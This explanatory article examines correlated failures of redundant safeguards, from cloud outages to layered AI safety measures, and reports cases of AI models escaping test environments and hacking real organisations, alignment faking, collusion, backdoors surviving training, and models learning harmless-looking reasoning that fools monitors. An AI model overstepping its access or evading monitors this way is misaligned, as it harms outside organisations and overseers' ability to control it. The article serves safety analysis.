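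Automatic switching can also remove healthy capacity. During the same outage, AWS's health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. Some working servers failed the checks, and the system took them out of service. Engineers had to turn off automatic failover to bring them back.

Other faults appear only when a backup goes into use. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned. It was designed to bypass the account-data system if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid answers instead, and the support centre locked out legitimate customers.

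A team can find many problems with a backup model provider by continuously sending it a small share of ordinary requests. These requests test the prompts, formats and login details, but checking whether the backup can handle the full load requires an occasional larger test. Without a planned backup, employees may improvise one that nobody has checked. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services.

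Notebookcheck suggests keeping a small model on one's own hardware. Such a model is less capable but doesn't depend on a cloud region or an internet connection, so it may be a useful last resort for simple tasks.

### Losing access, and the EU's redundancy rule

An application can lose access to a provider even when every server is working. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end the tool's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the cut-off date. Cursor has had about eleven weeks' notice, far more than an outage gives, but it needs a permanent replacement. Of the three providers that failed on 3 September, only OpenAI has no known connection to the Memphis site, so losing it would also make Cursor's remaining choice of models less varied.

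Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It lists technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. It doesn't require a second model provider or set a test for whether a backup shares a network or cloud region with the main system.

The EU has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

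## Safety measures that can fail for the same reason

Developers also use redundancy to keep AI systems from causing harm. In an approach called defence in depth, they combine several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. For example, a developer may train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. The protection these safeguards give together depends on whether they fail on the same cases.

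### Why a third layer may add little

Suppose that each of three layers misses 10% of dangerous cases. If the misses are independent, all three layers miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. If half of each layer's misses share one cause, the beta-factor model gives

$$0.05 + 0.95\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^3 = 5.01\%$$

which is 50 times as many.

| Dangerous cases that get past | Independent misses | Half of the misses shared |
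|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | 10% |
| Two layers | 1% | 5.26% |
| Three layers | 0.1% | 5.01% |

When half of the misses are shared, the second layer stops almost half of the cases that get past the first, but the third stops only about one in twenty of those that get past the second. A developer in this position would do better to look for the shared cause than to add a fourth layer.

Partly dependent layers are still useful, as the votes among student programs in the Launch Interceptor experiment were. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its Second Key Update, states that combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens overall protection. The February 2026 edition compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. Each slice has holes, which the other slices can cover.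 Dependent layers can do this too, but a developer of a dangerous system needs to know how much they help, since cutting a 10% failure rate to 5% and cutting it to 0.1% are both improvements.

### Seven techniques and seven conditions

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend, would fail in the same circumstances. In the paper's example, ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If a shared cause is behind a tenth of each technique's failures, that chance rises to 1%.

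Three of the seven techniques that Dung and Mai compare take few extra resources to add to current training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a second model, guided by written principles, to do some or all of the rating. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgments of a less capable supervisor, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

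The other four are more varied. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weak AI systems, and training then builds the combined skill into a stronger system. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world.

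Dung and Mai judged each technique against seven conditions that could make it fail. Their summary table gives these results:

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the extra cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
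| Models start pretending to be aligned early in their development | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
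| Training for good behaviour has dangerous effects in new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses, and RLHF has five of them. Using all three therefore gives a developer little extra protection against the five they share. For example, a person who can't tell whether a difficult claim is true may reward a model for a convincing falsehood. A second model that can't detect the falsehood would make the same mistake, like the verifiers that accepted wrong answers about medical images.

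Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. They also recommend public funding for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, since companies in a race are unlikely to accept the cost. Finally, they recommend more work on how models generalise, because six of the seven techniques depend on it.

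The case for iterated amplification is weaker than the table suggests. The table lists it as free of the problems with deception and collusion, but according to the paper's written analysis, it may be prone to both. If so, it has four weaknesses, twice as many as representation engineering.

The broader advice is to favor techniques whose failures overlap little with those of the others, even if they fail more often. Suppose a developer's existing safeguard misses 10% of dangerous cases. One candidate for a second safeguard misses only 5%, but the existing safeguard also misses four fifths of those, so the pair would miss 4% of dangerous cases. Another candidate misses 20%, but its misses are independent of the existing safeguard's, so that pair would miss only 2%.

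Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve, in case the current ones stop working. Someone would have to notice the failure to switch to these backups, but it isn't visible when a model pretends to be aligned.

### Shared conditions are not a measured correlation

The table records judgments about what could happen, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. The table doesn't show how often techniques that share a weakness would fail together. For example, suppose a condition has a 20% chance of arising, and two techniques each fail half the time when it does and never otherwise. Each technique then has a 10% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 5% if their failures are independent once the condition has arisen, 10% if they fail in the same half of those cases, and zero if they fail in opposite halves.

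The choice of conditions also makes the overlap look large. Dung and Mai picked general conditions that could affect many techniques and left out those specific to one family, such as the possibility that falsehoods are easier to argue for than truths in a debate. The share of crosses in the table therefore doesn't measure the share of all failures that would be joint. The table also doesn't weight the conditions by how likely they are.

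Cost differs from the other conditions because it doesn't make safety techniques fail at the same time. Instead, it keeps developers from using techniques that are too expensive and pushes companies towards the three cheap ones whose weaknesses overlap most.

Despite these objections, the main concern remains that safety measures can fail for the same reason. Experiments like those in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) come closest to measuring joint failure. In that paper, which Dung and Mai cite, several standard training methods together failed to remove a backdoor activated by a trigger. This shows that such methods can fail on the same problem, but not how often they would in practice.

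A better reply from a defender of layered safeguards is that the comparison covers mainly training and design. RLHF and RLAIF both shape the same model, so neither is a separate barrier once that model misbehaves, but a monitor or a restriction on network access could still stop it. Dung and Mai left out most such measures, which they regard as promising because they work so differently. In 2026, a group of security tests provided some evidence on whether these measures fail separately.

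### One test contractor and four AI companies

The company Irregular tests how well AI models can find and exploit security weaknesses. In 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests.

| Developer | Disclosed | What the model reached | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Systems of three organisations | A misunderstanding with the testing partner |
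| OpenAI | 4 August | A real website | A misconfigured test environment, after a misunderstanding with Irregular |
| Meta | 5 August | An outside company's service | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | 18 September | Systems of three companies | A misconfiguration by the testing partner |

The statements agree that the models had internet access they should not have had, but differ on who was responsible. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, report that Meta blamed Irregular alone, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding "between our evaluation partner and us". Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes Google's case to a misconfiguration by the testing partner.

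Anthropic's tests involved the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (*Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular later confirmed that all four companies' breaches were part of one issue.

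The four companies train their models separately, but for these tests they relied on one supplier for containment, the measures that limit what a model can reach. Their four disclosures should therefore count as roughly one failure in any estimate of how often containment fails. The disclosures provide more evidence about the models, since systems from all four companies attacked real targets under similar conditions. But calculating a failure rate for the models would require knowing how many others had the same access and did no harm.

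The same mistake also weakened a second safety measure, alignment training. According to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026), Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. A model trained not to attack real organisations may still attack one it believes is fictional, so the false description made alignment training a poor backup when containment failed. The training could still have prevented an attack, because a more cautious model might have noticed signs that a target was real and stopped.

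Detection was also slow. Google's incident happened in May, but Constantin reports that Irregular told the developers in late July. Meta learned of its case from Irregular, and Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. A monitor that watched for connections to the real internet, regardless of the model's or the contractor's assumptions about the test, would have been less likely to fail because of the original mistake.

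Using several contractors would reduce this kind of dependence between companies. Irregular is preparing a paper on best practice for containment, which could prevent a repeat. But if every tester adopted the same practice, any flaw in it would affect them all.

### OpenAI's safety cases

In a separate incident in July, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident led OpenAI to change its safeguards, and it later concluded that it should not rely on such environments alone to contain highly capable models.

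On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI wants developers to document the risks of a training run in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI extends the idea to training before deployment. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company already prepares safety cases before some training runs that it expects to raise a model's abilities significantly.

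The proposal has three parts, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes:

- **Alignment training:** Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, review the training data, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
- **Containment:** They should isolate the training environment and have other models repeatedly test its limits.
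- **Monitoring:** They should watch agents' actions as they happen, alert a person to signs of trouble and automatically pause the affected run.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also don't cover the use of finished models.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted developers to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. Such a count would help show whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose models make 100 attempts to exceed their limits and containment fails to stop ten. If monitoring catches 90 of the 100 attempts but only five of the ten that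 containment missed, the two safeguards probably share a weakness. A developer who records only the attempts that cause harm can't make this comparison.

### What would show that the layers fail separately?

OpenAI has reported one case in which containment failed and monitoring worked. In September a model reached the internet during training because of a network misconfiguration. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This case shows that the layers don't always fail together, but a single case is little evidence of how often they do.

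OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weaker evidence, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring partly in response to that incident. Replaying incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen would be a fairer test.

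The monitoring system includes a check for problems that its first stage misses. The first stage scans activity inside the model for warning signs, and OpenAI sends an AI reviewer a random 5% of what that stage does not flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If the reviewer found three real problems in the sample, that would suggest the first stage had missed about 60 in total. Finding none would be harder to interpret, because the reviewer might miss the same problems as the first stage. The sample also leaves out the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which skip the first stage and go straight to the reviewer.

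AI models do some of the work in every layer, which could be a common cause of failure. OpenAI proposes using agents to clean training data, has its strongest models test the containment, and uses other agents to investigate alerts. It expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If these agents come from the same family of models, one weakness in that family could affect all three layers. People could look for such a weakness by reviewing a random sample of the work from each layer.

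Training can also weaken monitoring directly. Monitors read a model's written reasoning, and if training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write it while behaving just as badly. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from the software that scores the model during training.

Outside assessors will check some of these layers. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research is one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. It will test two separate claims, one about whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and the other about whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. The second test can provide evidence that these safeguards are independent only if it includes models that fail the first, because a monitor that accurately reads the reasoning of well-behaved models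 may not do so for a model that has learned to deceive.

A small test can detect substantial overlap. If 5% of dangerous cases get past all three layers, a test of 60 varied cases has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Showing that no more than 0.1% get past all three would take about 3,000 cases with none getting through. The test cases also have to resemble the dangers the safeguards are meant to stop, and some of Dung and Mai's conditions, such as a sudden jump in abilities, are hard to reproduce. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so a developer would have to repeat the tests for each new model.
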